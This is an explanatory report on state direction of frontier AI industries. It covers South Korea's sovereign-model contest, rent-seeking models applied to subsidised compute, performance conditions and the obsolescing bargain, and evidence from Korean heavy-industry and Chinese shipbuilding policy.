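# How states direct frontier AI industries, and what checks that power

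## What it means for a state to direct an AI industry

A government directs an industry when it uses money, permissions or contracts to shape which firms grow, what they build and whom they serve. The frontier AI industry makes the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers need compute, meaning chips and data centres, to train and run those systems. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a small number of companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres.

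A state can direct an AI industry without owning its companies outright. It can use equity stakes, subsidies, firms' dependence on government orders, export controls and security vetoes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that the nationalisation of AI has already begun through these means. "Nationalisation" overstates the case, because a company can accept all of them and still answer mainly to private shareholders.

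"The state" is shorthand. The sociologist Peter Evans points out in *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), a study of the computer industries of Brazil, India and South Korea, that when a state "wants" something, some group of officials is pursuing a project that others in government may well oppose. Who those officials are and what they stand to gain matters a good deal in the rest of this report.

The benefit a government hands out is often a rent, which is income above what a firm or person would earn in open competition. A government creates a rent when it shields a firm from rivals or supplies it at below-market prices. Rent-seeking is the effort people spend to obtain rents from the state instead of producing something of value. A rent can cover a young firm's early losses or enrich a corrupt official, so its existence alone is little evidence of either good policy or corruption.

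### Funding, licensing and alliances

States direct AI industries with three kinds of instruments. One is funding, which includes grants, loans, tax relief, shareholdings and cheap compute. In June 2025 South Korea's science ministry launched a contest to build domestic AI models, aiming for about 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. The ministry eliminates teams in rounds and lets the winners use government-owned GPUs, the processors developers use to train AI, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Three teams remain, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. The government also plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate frontier programme starting in March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

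Licensing requires a firm to get official permission to sell a model or chip, or to choose its customers. *AI's Political Impact*, the sixth chapter of the same World Development Report, notes that the United States has controlled exports of advanced semiconductors since 2018 and that suppliers need government approval before they ship to restricted entities. Licensing costs the government very little, but it can determine whether a foreign buyer gets the chips at all.

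Alliances tie firms to the state through contracts and partnerships. In September 2026 the South Korean ministry chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud, the computing arm of the country's main web portal, to build AI for cybersecurity. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) lists 32 companies and institutions, including a nuclear power operator. The government lends up to 256 GPUs for ten months, while Naver and LG supply 4,256. Because the state provides only about one GPU in eighteen, the members are probably attracted more by the data they get from operators of critical infrastructure and the trial of their models in seven strategic sectors, including defence and finance.

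That contract contains a subsidy, and the families often overlap. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, similarly defines AI industrial policy as a set of investment, regulatory and government-spending strategies. Kalash argues that a government using several of these strategies at once cannot credibly act as shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firm barriers between the roles. For example, a government that owns part of a company loses money when it fines that company.

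External checks can limit such conflicts. An external check is a person or body outside the directing authority that can see, refuse, delay or reverse its decisions. In August 2026 the ministry running the Korean contest eliminated a startup, Motif Technologies, whose model had scored 47 on an independent index of AI performance. The three surviving teams had scored 37, 35 and 31. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked for the detailed scores and criteria, and that the ministry defended its weighting and promised to rule on the objection within 15 days. In October the same three teams were still in the contest. This is not evidence of favouritism, since benchmarks carried only part of the marks, but Motif had to appeal to the body that had eliminated it. The National Assembly, by contrast, is an external check on the new frontier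 programme, because the ministry planned to open applications only after legislators had reviewed the budget.

### Why governments intervene

Cost is the most obvious reason for a state to get involved. A frontier developer must pay for chips, data centres, data and scarce researchers before it sells anything. *AI's Political Impact* puts expected AI investment by the largest US cloud companies at about 2 percent of American GDP in 2026, roughly the share that went to railways in the 1860s. Private investors in a smaller economy may be unable to raise that much money, or unwilling to risk it.

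An investing firm also creates benefits that it cannot collect. It trains engineers who leave for other employers, and its suppliers learn skills that they use for other customers. Because the firm bears the whole cost but captures only part of the return, it invests less than would suit the country. Evans borrows a phrase from the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that certain sectors create a "multidimensional conspiracy" in favour of development by drawing out entrepreneurs, spilling benefits into other industries and building a political coalition for growth. A sector may not do this in every period. Evans notes that textiles did it for eighteenth-century England but were unlikely to do it for India two hundred years later. Officials who back AI on these grounds are therefore assuming that their country has entered the industry early enough to get these benefits.

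The remaining arguments concern security and dependence on foreign suppliers, and both have recently become prominent in South Korea. According to The Korea Times, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly that the country needed a frontier project partly to respond to cybersecurity threats. Dependence is hard to escape even where models are free to download, because a country that runs them at scale needs either its own data centres, which use chips that the major powers control, or a commercial cloud provider, often from one of the same powers.

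In *AI's Political Impact*, World Bank staff doubt that building AI at home is the right approach for most countries, and warn that "AI sovereignty" can become a development trap. A domestic data centre still relies on foreign hardware and software, and the more countries duplicate one another's systems, the more each pays. They recommend using several suppliers for each layer of the technology, together with open models. The advice is for developing countries, and South Korea is far better placed than most of those, but its experience lends the warning some support. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, told reporters that the gap with the leading models had widened since April 2026 and that the ministry had had to reconsider its 95 percent target, barely a year after the contest began.

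### Developmental and predatory states

Even when a state has a good reason to intervene, officials may not act on it, or may use it as cover for other aims. Scholars of industrialisation have long contrasted developmental states, which use their power over firms to raise the productivity of the whole economy, with predatory states, whose rulers use that power to extract income for themselves and their allies.

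The political scientist Chalmers Johnson made the developmental state a subject of debate in 1982 with a study of Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). His later essay *Political institutions and economic performance* describes the elite such a state requires. Its members treat growth as a fundamental goal and do not put their own privileges first. They also accept that they need markets to keep firms efficient and restrain corruption, so they steer private companies by changing the companies' incentives.

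Evans compared how states were organised, because the two labels would explain nothing if they merely named good and bad results. His predatory case was Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) under Mobutu Sese Seko. Mobutu gave the most lucrative posts to some fifty trusted kinsmen, and lower officials charged for whatever they controlled. Mobutu himself remarked, "Everything is for sale, everything is bought in our country." Income per head fell by about 2 percent a year over his first 25 years in power, and by one estimate only some 6,000 of the country's 90,000 miles of road were left. Evans concluded that Zaire suffered from having almost no bureaucracy, in the sense of officials who win their posts on merit, follow rules and expect a long career. Many economists of the time blamed failures of this kind on too much bureaucracy. The regime was effective at repression, and it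 deliberately broke up organised groups, because any group strong enough to press for development was also a possible rival.

Japan's MITI was at the opposite extreme. As few as 2 or 3 percent of candidates passed the higher civil service examination. The ministry combined funding and licensing powers, with a say over development loans, foreign currency, tax breaks and licences to import technology. Its officials also worked closely with companies. Officials and business leaders gathered data and worked out policy together in standing councils, and the deputy directors of the ministry's industry bureaus may have spent most of their time with company staff.

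Evans called this combination "embedded autonomy". The bureaucracy is close enough to firms to learn from them and to rely on them to carry out its plans. It is also independent enough to refuse them, because its officials' careers depend on the civil service. It needs both qualities, because isolated officials do not know what firms can do, and those who are close to firms but lack independence end up serving the firms' interests.

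Taiwan's textile policy of the early 1950s illustrates both halves. K. Y. Yin, a government official, decided against the advice of American-trained economists that the island should spin its own cotton, when no local investor would yet take the risk. His scheme supplied the mills with raw cotton, advanced their working capital and bought everything they made, while the government limited imports and new entrants. Production rose by 200 percent in three years. Many Latin American governments gave similar support, but Taiwan's government then made export quotas depend on quality and price, and reduced protection over time. The mill owners had strong reasons to resist these changes, and a weaker bureaucracy would probably have given in.

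Scholars disagree about how much credit the officials deserve. Johnson argued against Milton and Rose Friedman, who attributed East Asia's success to private markets. Evans names two weaknesses of his own model. The state's close ties were with industrialists and excluded labour, and the model's success weakened those ties. The computer firms that governments had supported in Brazil, India and South Korea grew strong enough to ally with foreign corporations, and then needed the state less. The economist Thandika Mkandawire, in *Thinking About Developmental States in Africa*, adds that a state needs some social anchoring to keep it from using its autonomy in a predatory way.

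Frontier AI also fits the model less well in another respect. Japanese and Korean officials had leverage partly because capital was scarce and they controlled much of it. The leading AI companies can raise enormous sums themselves. *AI's Political Impact* observes that officials who regulate these companies sometimes rely on them to explain what the technology does. Under those conditions, a government can easily become close to the companies but would have to work to be independent of them.

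### Who gains and who rules

Judging how a state directs its AI industry involves two separate questions. The economic question is whether the gains reach the population broadly or a few firms and officials capture them. The political question is whether several bodies share power and restrain one another or a small group holds it. Treating the developmental state as the good case and the predatory state as the bad one merges these questions.

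| | Power dispersed | Power concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains broad** | Austria under social democracy, where the state's close ties extended to organised labour | Taiwan under the Kuomintang and South Korea under Park Chung Hee: fast, widely shared growth under authoritarian rule |
| **Gains captured** | Indonesia's temporary national data centre, where officials rigged the tender for kickbacks and were then held to account | Zaire under Mobutu, where the ruler's circle took the income and faced no effective restraint |

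The Indonesian case is recent and concerns a single project, while the others describe whole regimes. Evans, the source for the Austrian case, calls his evidence on it suggestive.

People overlook the top right cell. By Johnson's figures, income per head in 1950 was $224 in Taiwan and $373 in Brazil; by 1980 it was $2,720 in Taiwan and $1,780 in Brazil. The Kuomintang monopolised political power in Taiwan throughout, and Johnson thought this was connected to the growth, because a government that expects to last gives investors a longer horizon. He did not recommend authoritarian rule, which he noted was the most common form of government on earth and very rarely came with fast and equitable growth. Its aims were not stable either. In the 1930s and 1940s, Japan's elite took all powers for itself and neglected its economic goals.

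Growth does not reliably loosen such a hold either. In *The Democratization of South Korea*, Johnson found that the country's middle class, so far as one existed, did not champion democracy under the first five republics. States do move between cells, though. The Kuomintang was largely predatory on the Chinese mainland, but after it fled to Taiwan and left its most corrupt associates behind, it rebuilt its party and bureaucracy.

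The same separation applies to AI. Capability (what an AI system can do) is concentrated when few people decide who may use the strongest systems and for what. A government could supply every school and clinic with cheap AI and still leave that decision to a handful of officials and executives.

### Three ways of losing the gains

In *AI's Political Impact*, World Bank staff examine the relation between governments and AI firms from an economic perspective. They ask how a country that has secured access to AI can still waste it, and they describe three outcomes. They attribute all three partly to an imbalance of power between the firms that supply AI and the states that both depend on it and regulate it.

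Competition for investment leads states to make costly concessions. Uzbekistan has offered tax exemptions and discounted electricity to AI and data centre investors, and India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. Each offer may attract a project, but when countries keep outbidding one another, the public carries much of the risk and the firms take a large share of the return. Lobbying also pushes states towards concessions. The chapter reports that the number of firms lobbying in the United States on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, although the count covers science, computing and manufacturing generally, so it only loosely measures pressure over AI.

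Unpredictable use of state power discourages investment. Before a company builds a data centre, it can go elsewhere, so the government has to compete for it. Once the data centre is built, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, reopen the terms for land and electricity or, at the extreme, seize the asset. Economists call this shift in bargaining power the obsolescing bargain. Investors anticipate it and protect themselves by making shorter commitments, requiring higher returns and transferring fewer skills. World Bank staff stress that firms routinely invest under heavy regulation but fear sudden changes in the rules. A state that wants to attract AI firms without conceding everything therefore has to be able to limit its own power to change the terms later.

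The third outcome is a relationship between state and industry that is too close to serve the public. In the Indonesian case, a small group of officials steered the data centre contract to a chosen company, which cost the state an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah. Prosecution stopped that scheme, but favouritism can become systemic where nobody intervenes. Studies from several countries consistently find that politically connected firms tend to survive, while industries with many of them have lower growth and productivity.

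The danger in this last category comes from personal data as well as money. Technology companies hold a lot of personal information, and governments request it increasingly often, sometimes for legitimate security or law enforcement reasons. Each request makes the next one seem more normal. The remaining protection is that companies resist overreach and governments use their access sparingly, but a change of management or government can end that restraint.

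## How state support produces growth or rents

Funding, licences and contracts can all create rents. Suppose a government owns 10,000 AI chips and leases them out for a year at $1 per chip per hour below the market price. A year has 8,760 hours, so a firm that gets all the chips saves $87.6 million. Firms will spend money to win a prize of that size. Whether the country gains depends largely on what they spend it on and what the winner does afterwards.

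### The cost of competing for a licence

When a government caps imports of a good, the domestic price rises above the world price, and whoever holds an import licence keeps the difference. Economists had long counted paperwork and delay among the drawbacks of licensing. In *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licences in developing countries, Anne Krueger added the labour and capital firms use up competing for the licences.

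Krueger estimated that rents in India in 1964 came to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income, and that import licences accounted for about 70 percent of them. For Turkey, she used a sample covering about a tenth of its imports in 1968. The sampled goods cost importers 1,443 million lira, including duties, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50 percent markup for their ordinary costs, she attributed the remaining 1,404 million lira to the value of the licences. For imports as a whole, that implied rents of about 15 percent of Turkey's output.

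Those figures measure the rents. To work out how much is wasted in competing for them, Krueger modelled a country that grows food and trades some of it for imports. Once the government caps imports, traders earn more than farmers, so people leave farming to compete for import licences. They keep leaving until the average income in trade, counting those who fail to get a licence, equals the farm wage. At that point the total rent equals the farm wage multiplied by the number of people chasing licences without moving any goods. The country therefore loses food worth roughly the whole rent, in addition to the usual loss from having fewer imports.

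In *Rent-Seeking as Process* (2000), the economist Mushtaq Khan doubts that anyone can infer the waste from the total value of rents, because what a firm spends to win a rent may differ from what society loses. A bribe, for example, moves money from a firm to an official and uses up little labour. Krueger had partly answered this objection by arguing that if government posts bring in bribes, people will collect degrees and sit through unemployment to get one, and that effort is a real loss to society. Even so, her percentages are best read as upper limits on the waste from the rents she counted.

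### How much firms spend

Gordon Tullock had made a similar argument about monopolies and tariffs in 1967, and he later proposed a simple model of a contest that predicts how much firms spend on lobbying. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, sets out the mathematics. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all lobbying spending, much as a person's chance in a lottery equals their share of the tickets.

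Suppose n identical firms lobby for a rent worth R. If one firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is R·x/(x + Y) − x. The firm raises x until one more dollar of lobbying adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when R·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Identical firms spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. Each firm therefore spends x = R(n − 1)/n², and together they spend R(n − 1)/n.

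For the chips, R is $87.6 million:

| Firms competing | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $21.9 million | $43.8 million | $21.9 million |
| 4 | $16.4 million | $65.7 million | $5.5 million |
| 10 | $7.9 million | $78.8 million | $0.9 million |

Four firms competing for the rent together spend three quarters of it on lobbying. The winner makes a net gain of $71.2 million, and each of the other three loses $16.4 million. Lobbying was still a reasonable choice for every firm, because each expected to make a profit. If any firm could join the contest, and each could earn $1 million from other work instead, nine would enter and together spend $77.9 million on lobbying.

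The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the firms value the chips equally, lobby equally well and do not mind risk, that each knows how many rivals it has, and that lobbying produces nothing useful. It also assumes that influence is strictly proportional to spending. Tullock's more general version replaces this last assumption with a number, ε, for how strongly spending affects the outcome. For values up to 1, total spending becomes εR(n − 1)/n. At ε = 0.5 the four firms spend $32.9 million, and at zero, where money has no influence, they spend nothing. Discretion, meaning an official's freedom to decide a case without published criteria or stated reasons, probably raises ε, because lobbying can affect more of the decision when no criteria settle it.

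At the other extreme, the biggest spender always wins. Hillman and Long (2017) explain in *Rent Seeking* that equal firms then spend, in total, the whole rent on average, however many firms compete. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* analyses how their total spending in a single contest can exceed the rent.

Firms spend less on lobbying when the prize is worth much more to one than to another. Suppose only two firms compete, and the chips are worth $87.6 million to one and $21.9 million to the other. By Hillman and Long's formula, they spend $17.5 million between them, and the stronger firm wins four times out of five. Modest lobbying is therefore weak evidence of a fair process, since firms may also spend little because everyone expects the same firm to win.

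Tullock noticed that firms lobby less than his theory predicts, and Hillman and Long relay his two explanations. First, much lobbying in rich democracies seeks a policy that benefits a whole industry, so each firm is tempted to leave the work to the others. Second, politicians who answer to voters have to hand out favours indirectly. Tullock's example was a city that ran nearly empty buses because it could not openly pay the drivers to do nothing. Cheap chips could also disguise a favour, since voters would notice a cheque for $87.6 million more readily than a low hourly price. In an autocracy, rulers have less need to hide favours, and a firm has fewer people to persuade.

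### Other ways to hand out the same chips

An auction would remove most of the prize. If enough firms bid, the price of the chips rises to the market level, and the $87.6 million goes to the treasury. Krueger made a similar comparison between import quotas and tariffs. A tariff can cut imports by as much as a quota, but the government collects the money and firms have no licences to compete for. Under an auction, firms would still have a reason to lobby over who may bid. An auction also favours whoever has the most cash, so a university laboratory with a good idea might get no chips. To help such users, a government could auction most of the chips and spend the proceeds on grants, although firms and laboratories would then compete for the grants.

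Allocating the chips by a published rule limits what an official can sell, but a rule can also cause waste. Krueger found that when governments gave out import licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built more capacity than they had materials to use. She also found that when governments divided licences among all the wholesalers who applied, too many small wholesalers went into business.

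The same could happen with chips. Suppose the government divides the 10,000 chips in proportion to what each firm has spent on data centres. A firm's share of the spending then determines its share of the chips, just as it determined the firm's chance of winning in Tullock's contest. If the extra buildings stand idle, four firms again waste $65.7 million, even though nobody lobbies and no official is dishonest. A rule based on something firms can no longer change, such as their size two years ago, would prevent this spending race, but it would also shut out newcomers.

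Under a performance condition, the government sets a measurable target, such as the quality of a model that every domestic business may use, and takes the chips back from any firm that misses the target. Firms may still spend as much to win as they would without the condition, but they have reason to spend it on engineers. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing valuable, which a government concerned with public welfare would stop, from contests such as research competitions, which it might subsidise. The gain depends on how hard the target is to fake. If a firm can tune its model to a known test, doing so will be cheaper than building a better model.

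A government could also avoid the contest by naming one firm in advance. Krueger's model implies that giving all the licences to a single importer usually leaves the country with a higher total income than letting many compete for them, because nobody wastes effort competing, but that importer then gets the whole rent. In her view, any government that restricts trade must either show open favouritism or accept the waste from competition. For AI, favouritism may be the more serious problem, since the chosen firm gains control over compute as well as money.

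### Support in exchange for exports

South Korea is the best-known case of a government that attached performance conditions to rents on a large scale. Alice Amsden's study of its industrialisation, *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), describes how the state gave the big business groups long-term loans at interest rates below inflation, but demanded that they invest the money productively instead of speculating with it. The state also protected their home market while requiring them to export. Amsden contrasts this with Turkey and India, where governments mostly gave subsidies without such conditions. The American Prospect's *East Asia's Challenge* (1990) groups Japan and Taiwan with South Korea. It adds that every successful developmental state disciplined its workers, but these three also disciplined business.

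Exports made a good target because foreign customers judged the products. A Korean ministry could misjudge the quality of a firm's steel, or take a bribe to overlook its flaws, but a foreign buyer had no reason to do either. Firms could still inflate their export figures by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money from customers at home, but these figures were much harder to manipulate than a ministry's opinion.

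Amsden writes in *Third World Industrialization* that the government both subsidised exporters generously and coerced them through export targets. If a firm ignored the official investment plans, the authorities might examine its tax returns closely or its bank might not renew its loans. The government could use such methods to discipline a lazy company or, just as easily, to punish one that had backed the wrong politician. Economists still dispute how much the targets contributed to the growth that followed.

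### Rents that pay for learning

The case for giving a firm a rent usually rests on learning. Khan (2013), in *Political Settlements and the Design of Technology Policy*, asks why a firm in a developing country can buy the same machines as its foreign rivals, pay lower wages, and still fail to compete. The firm lacks the knowledge of how to organise production, from lining up the machines to controlling quality and managing stock. People acquire this knowledge mostly by doing the work, so the firm has to operate at a loss while it learns. Private lenders hesitate to cover the loss because they cannot make sure that managers will try hard. A subsidy can cover it, but can also let the managers put in less effort.

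In *Rents, Rent-seeking and Economic Development*, Khan counts monopoly profits, subsidies, illegal transfers and the temporary profits of innovators all as rents, and argues that some harm growth while others are essential to it. A rent meant to pay for learning needs a credible threat to end it. If the firm learns nothing, the rent only transfers income to it from taxpayers or customers. Rents that produce learning and rents that don't can look identical in a budget.

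Conditions must also fit the reason for the support. If firms invest too little in training because their workers leave, the government must check the quality of the training. If nobody knows whether an industry can succeed in the country, a short trial with a fixed end is enough. Support that helps firms learn is harder to limit in advance, because learning takes different amounts of time in different industries and even in different firms. Officials must keep judging progress, so they need more skill and have more opportunities for favouritism.

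In *Rent-Seeking as Process*, Khan defines the net effect of rent-seeking as the social value of the rent minus the cost of seeking it. Suppose the four firms spend $65.7 million on lobbying, and the winner uses the chips to develop skills worth $200 million more to the country than what the chips would have produced elsewhere. The country gains $134.3 million. If the winner learns nothing and the chips produce only what they would have produced elsewhere, the country loses the same $65.7 million spent on lobbying.

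Khan thinks the fast-growing Asian economies had plenty of rent-seeking but created more useful rents than the slower-growing ones. An early 1980s corruption index, based on the views of international businesspeople, gave India 5.3, South Korea 5.7 and Thailand 1.5, where 10 meant no corruption. During the 1980s, India's economy grew by 5.8 percent a year, South Korea's by 9.5 percent and Thailand's by 7.6 percent. Roh Tae Woo, a former South Korean president, admitted in 1995 that he had accumulated about $650 million during five years in office. The comparison covers few countries and the index is crude, as Khan acknowledges, but the evidence counts against the belief that low corruption explains East Asian growth.

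Khan's argument from learning concerns firms that are mastering technology others already use and that can expect only ordinary profits once they succeed. A country trying to catch up with the leading models is in a similar position. Companies that already lead can raise private money on the prospect of very large profits, so support for them needs a different justification.

One justification for state support is that other firms learn from what a leading firm discovers. *Good Rents versus Bad Rents*, which applies a model of economic growth to data on French manufacturers, distinguishes two sources of high profit margins. A firm may have made better products, which other firms can learn from, or it may produce more cheaply in ways they learn nothing from. In the model, a planner would move research only towards firms of the first type. By this reasoning, an AI company that publishes its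 methods has a better claim to support than an equally profitable one that keeps them secret.

### Withdrawing support from an important firm

Every performance condition relies on the state's threat to withdraw support from a firm that misses its target. That threat is weak, because successful support makes a firm harder to abandon. Suppose a supported AI company misses its target after hospitals and tax offices have come to rely on its model. Ending the support would save the government $87.6 million a year, but replacing the model would cost $200 million and disrupt services, so the government will probably renew the support. If the company expected this, the condition gave it little reason to try to meet the target.

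According to Khan's work on technology policy, South Korea carried out its threats to withdraw rents that were not producing results, and sometimes transferred entire plants to new managers and owners. The transfers punished the owners without the country losing the factories. In many other countries, governments protected young industries that never became competitive, and subsidies grew because officials could not withdraw them. Some development banks closed after borrowers failed to repay cheap loans.

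Khan attributes the difference to the political settlement, his term for how bargaining power and ability are distributed among a country's organisations. A firm with powerful allies often finds it easier to get a condition softened than to meet it. The independence of officials, which Evans described as half of embedded autonomy, is one protection against this, but few countries can build an independent bureaucracy quickly. Khan rejects the conclusion that all countries without one should avoid industrial policy. India, Thailand and Malaysia also succeeded in particular industries, with policies their governments could enforce.

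He illustrates the choice with pollution. A government can tax polluters, but powerful companies may evade the tax or block accurate monitoring. Paying companies for each reduction costs the government money, but it may work better because they have less reason to resist. By the same reasoning, a government that doubts it can take chips away from a large AI company could pay the company a bonus after it meets its target. If the company failed, officials would only have to withhold the bonus. But a young firm needs help before it has results, so a bonus mainly suits companies that can finance themselves.

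The form of support also affects how easily a government can withdraw it. A government cannot easily recover a cash grant that a firm has spent, but it can reassign chips it owns, as South Korea's science ministry can when it eliminates a team from its model contest. Supporting several teams at once also makes it easier to drop one. Neither method helps much once a single company operates a system the state cannot do without. To keep the threat of withdrawal credible, officials therefore have to pay for a second supplier before they need one, even though the spending looks wasteful at the time.

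### When investors fear the state

A state strong enough to discipline firms can also frighten them away. Once a company has built something it cannot move, such as a chip factory or a data centre, bargaining power shifts towards the host government, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. *AI's Political Impact* lists rules on keeping data inside the country among the demands a government can then add.

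The fear of such demands can stop an investment, as a simple example shows. A company is considering a data centre that costs $1 billion to build. Over its life the centre will earn $1.3 billion after running costs, and the government has promised to take $200 million of that in tax. (All amounts are in today's money.) The company expects a profit of $100 million, so it would build. Suppose that once the centre is built, the company could recover only $400 million by selling the equipment. It would then keep operating even if the government raised its take to $800 million, because it would still receive $500 million. The company would lose $500 million on the project, compared with $600 million if it sold the equipment.

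The company considers this risk before it builds. If it sees a 20 percent chance that the government will raise its take to $800 million, its expected profit falls from $100 million to a loss of $20 million, and it does not build. Any chance above one in six would stop the project. The government then loses the $200 million in tax it would have collected, even if it never meant to break its promise. World Bank staff do not estimate how much investment this fear prevents.

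Data centres are probably less exposed than mines or dams, the usual examples of this problem. An operator can ship some of the chips abroad if the authorities allow it, though the land, buildings and grid connections can't be moved. Chips also age quickly, so if a government imposes harsher terms on the operator, companies may decline to bring in the next generation.

Taxpayers need the government to be able to end support for a firm that fails, while investors need to know that it cannot change the terms whenever it likes. A condition in the original agreement can satisfy both if it states what the firm must achieve, by what date, and what happens if it falls short. A government that takes back chips under such a condition is enforcing the agreement rather than changing its terms. Courts and legislatures can make the government's promise more believable by holding the government to it.

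Such clauses are hard to write for frontier AI because a fixed target can go out of date within months. South Korea's ministry had to reconsider even a target that moved with the world's best models. If officials may revise a target freely, they can lower it to save a firm they favour or raise it to make a rival fail. The agreement can reduce that risk by specifying in advance how often the target changes, which published results determine the new target, and who outside the ministry calculates it.

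## What past industrial policies achieved

A supported industry may grow fast mostly for other reasons, because officials often choose industries that would have grown anyway. Even when support does cause growth, the growth may be worth less than the support cost. To measure a policy's effect, economists have to estimate what would have happened without it. Some compare supported industries with unsupported ones, before and after the policy began. Others fit a mathematical model of an industry to real data, then run it without the subsidies.

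### South Korea's heavy industry drive

Until 1973 South Korea rewarded exporters in much the same way regardless of what they made. In January of that year President Park Chung Hee's government began to favour six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, attributes this change mainly to military fears. President Nixon had declared in 1969 that the United States would no longer provide direct military support to its allies in Asia. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the 1960s building one. Steel and machinery were inputs for weapons, and the country could also export them.

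The government steered credit towards these industries. Subsidised "policy loans" made up half of all domestic credit, and their interest rates averaged 5 percentage points less than ordinary loans. Firms in the six sectors also got tax breaks and exemptions from import duties. The government wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of exports by 1980, and they passed that share by 1983.

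Lane used industrial surveys from 1967 to 1986 to compare the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing, taking 1972 as the starting point. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have grown in parallel without the drive. They did so from 1967 to 1972, which supports the assumption but cannot prove it.

After 1973, output in the targeted industries grew 128 percent more than in the others. For example, if output in an untargeted industry doubled, output in a comparable targeted one rose to about four and a half times its starting level. Relative to other industries, output per worker rose 17 percent and prices fell almost 10 percent. The lead lasted after the government withdrew its support in 1979, and the export gains were strongest in the 1980s.

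Much of the extra output came from using more resources. Relative to other manufacturers, the targeted industries increased employment by 64 percent, investment by 81 percent and purchases of materials by 109 percent. Between 1980 and 1986, their plants produced at most about 6 percent more than other plants from the same labour and capital, and on some measures no more.

Industries that bought from the targeted sectors also benefited. After 1973, an untargeted industry's value added was about 4.4 percent higher for each additional percentage point of its inputs that came from those sectors. Industries that bought more from them also had lower prices, although that trend may have begun before the drive. Suppliers to the targeted sectors gained little. Investment elsewhere in manufacturing did not fall, so the drive does not seem to have deprived other industries of capital.

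The main threat to these results is that officials may have picked industries that were about to grow anyway. Foreign lenders did not expect such growth, and in 1969 the World Bank helped to block a South Korean steel mill, concluding that the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel". Lane also compared South Korea's exports with those of countries at a similar level of development, and found that the targeted products were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to become export specialities in South Korea.

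Lane does not measure what the drive cost or whether it made the country as a whole richer. The money might have produced more in other uses. The comparison also covers loans, tax breaks and duty exemptions together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

### Growth without political restraint

The drive began only after Park had removed the main limits on his power. In late 1972 he declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and introduced the Yushin constitution, which let him appoint a third of the legislature and rule by emergency decree. After the head of his intelligence service killed him in 1979, the next government, also autocratic, dismantled most of the drive's support for industry.

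South Korea is therefore evidence that industries can grow quickly under a ruler whom nobody can restrain, but poor evidence that they need one. Every industry in Lane's comparison operated under the same constitution, so comparing them does not measure the constitution's effect. Estimating that effect would require a similar country that ran the same programme under a democratic government, and no such country exists.

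Lane argues that the military threat kept the policy coherent, and that officials chose the sectors for strategic reasons, not because companies lobbied for them. That makes the results easier to interpret but harder to apply elsewhere. They suggest what industrial policy can do when rulers have a strong reason to make the industry succeed. A government that chooses sectors under pressure from companies might achieve much less with the same loans and tax breaks.

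### Chinese ships and the price of market share

South Korea later became the world's leading shipbuilder, and in the 2000s China set out to overtake it. Chinese yards built less than 10 percent of the world's ships at the turn of the century. China made shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010, and by 2009 it was the largest producer. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) ask what this growth cost and which subsidies worked best.

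Nobody has published a full record of the subsidies, so the economists had to infer them. They used data from 1998 to 2014 on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards. In their model, each yard decides how many ships to build, and Chinese firms also decide whether to enter the industry, expand or leave. The economists estimated the costs that would explain firms' choices. They treated any drop in Chinese costs after 2006 that nothing else in the model explained as a subsidy. They then simulated the industry with and without the subsidies up to 2050.

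By this estimate, China spent 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) between 2006 and 2013, nearly half the industry's revenue over that period. About 431 billion yuan helped new shipyards enter the industry, through measures such as cheap coastal land and quick licensing. The rest lowered the cost of building ships or expanding yards.

The subsidies raised China's share of the world shipbuilding market by 42 percent. However, 70 percent of the extra Chinese production replaced ships that yards in other countries would have built. South Korea's share fell from 48 to 39 percent and Japan's from 23 to 20 percent. Lower ship prices saved shipowners worldwide 290 billion yuan, but only a small part of that went to Chinese owners.

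For every 100 yuan of subsidy, the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders rose by only 18 yuan. Counting the gains to Chinese shipowners raises the figure to 24. Each type of subsidy would have done better alone:

| Subsidies in place | Extra profit per 100 yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| All three together | 18 yuan |
| Entry only | 32 yuan |
| Production only | 50 yuan |
| Investment only | 74 yuan |

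Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, high-cost yards that would otherwise have stayed out. From 2006 to 2013, 143 firms entered, compared with 64 in a simulation without subsidies. Many of the new yards stood idle when demand collapsed after the financial crisis.

The government also timed its spending poorly. It handed out about 90 percent of the money during the boom of 2006 to 2008, when yards were already busy and expansion was expensive. In a simulation of production and investment subsidies alone, every 100 yuan raised profits by 38 yuan when spent in the boom and by 70 yuan when spent in the slump.

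Profit may be the wrong measure of China's shipbuilding subsidies if the government had other goals. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the larger fleet cut freight rates by 6 percent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. The increase in trade doesn't measure the net benefit, because a country also has to produce what it exports and pay for what it imports. The economists also found signs that state-owned yards with commercial business built several times as many military ships over the period, but their data on this are thin.

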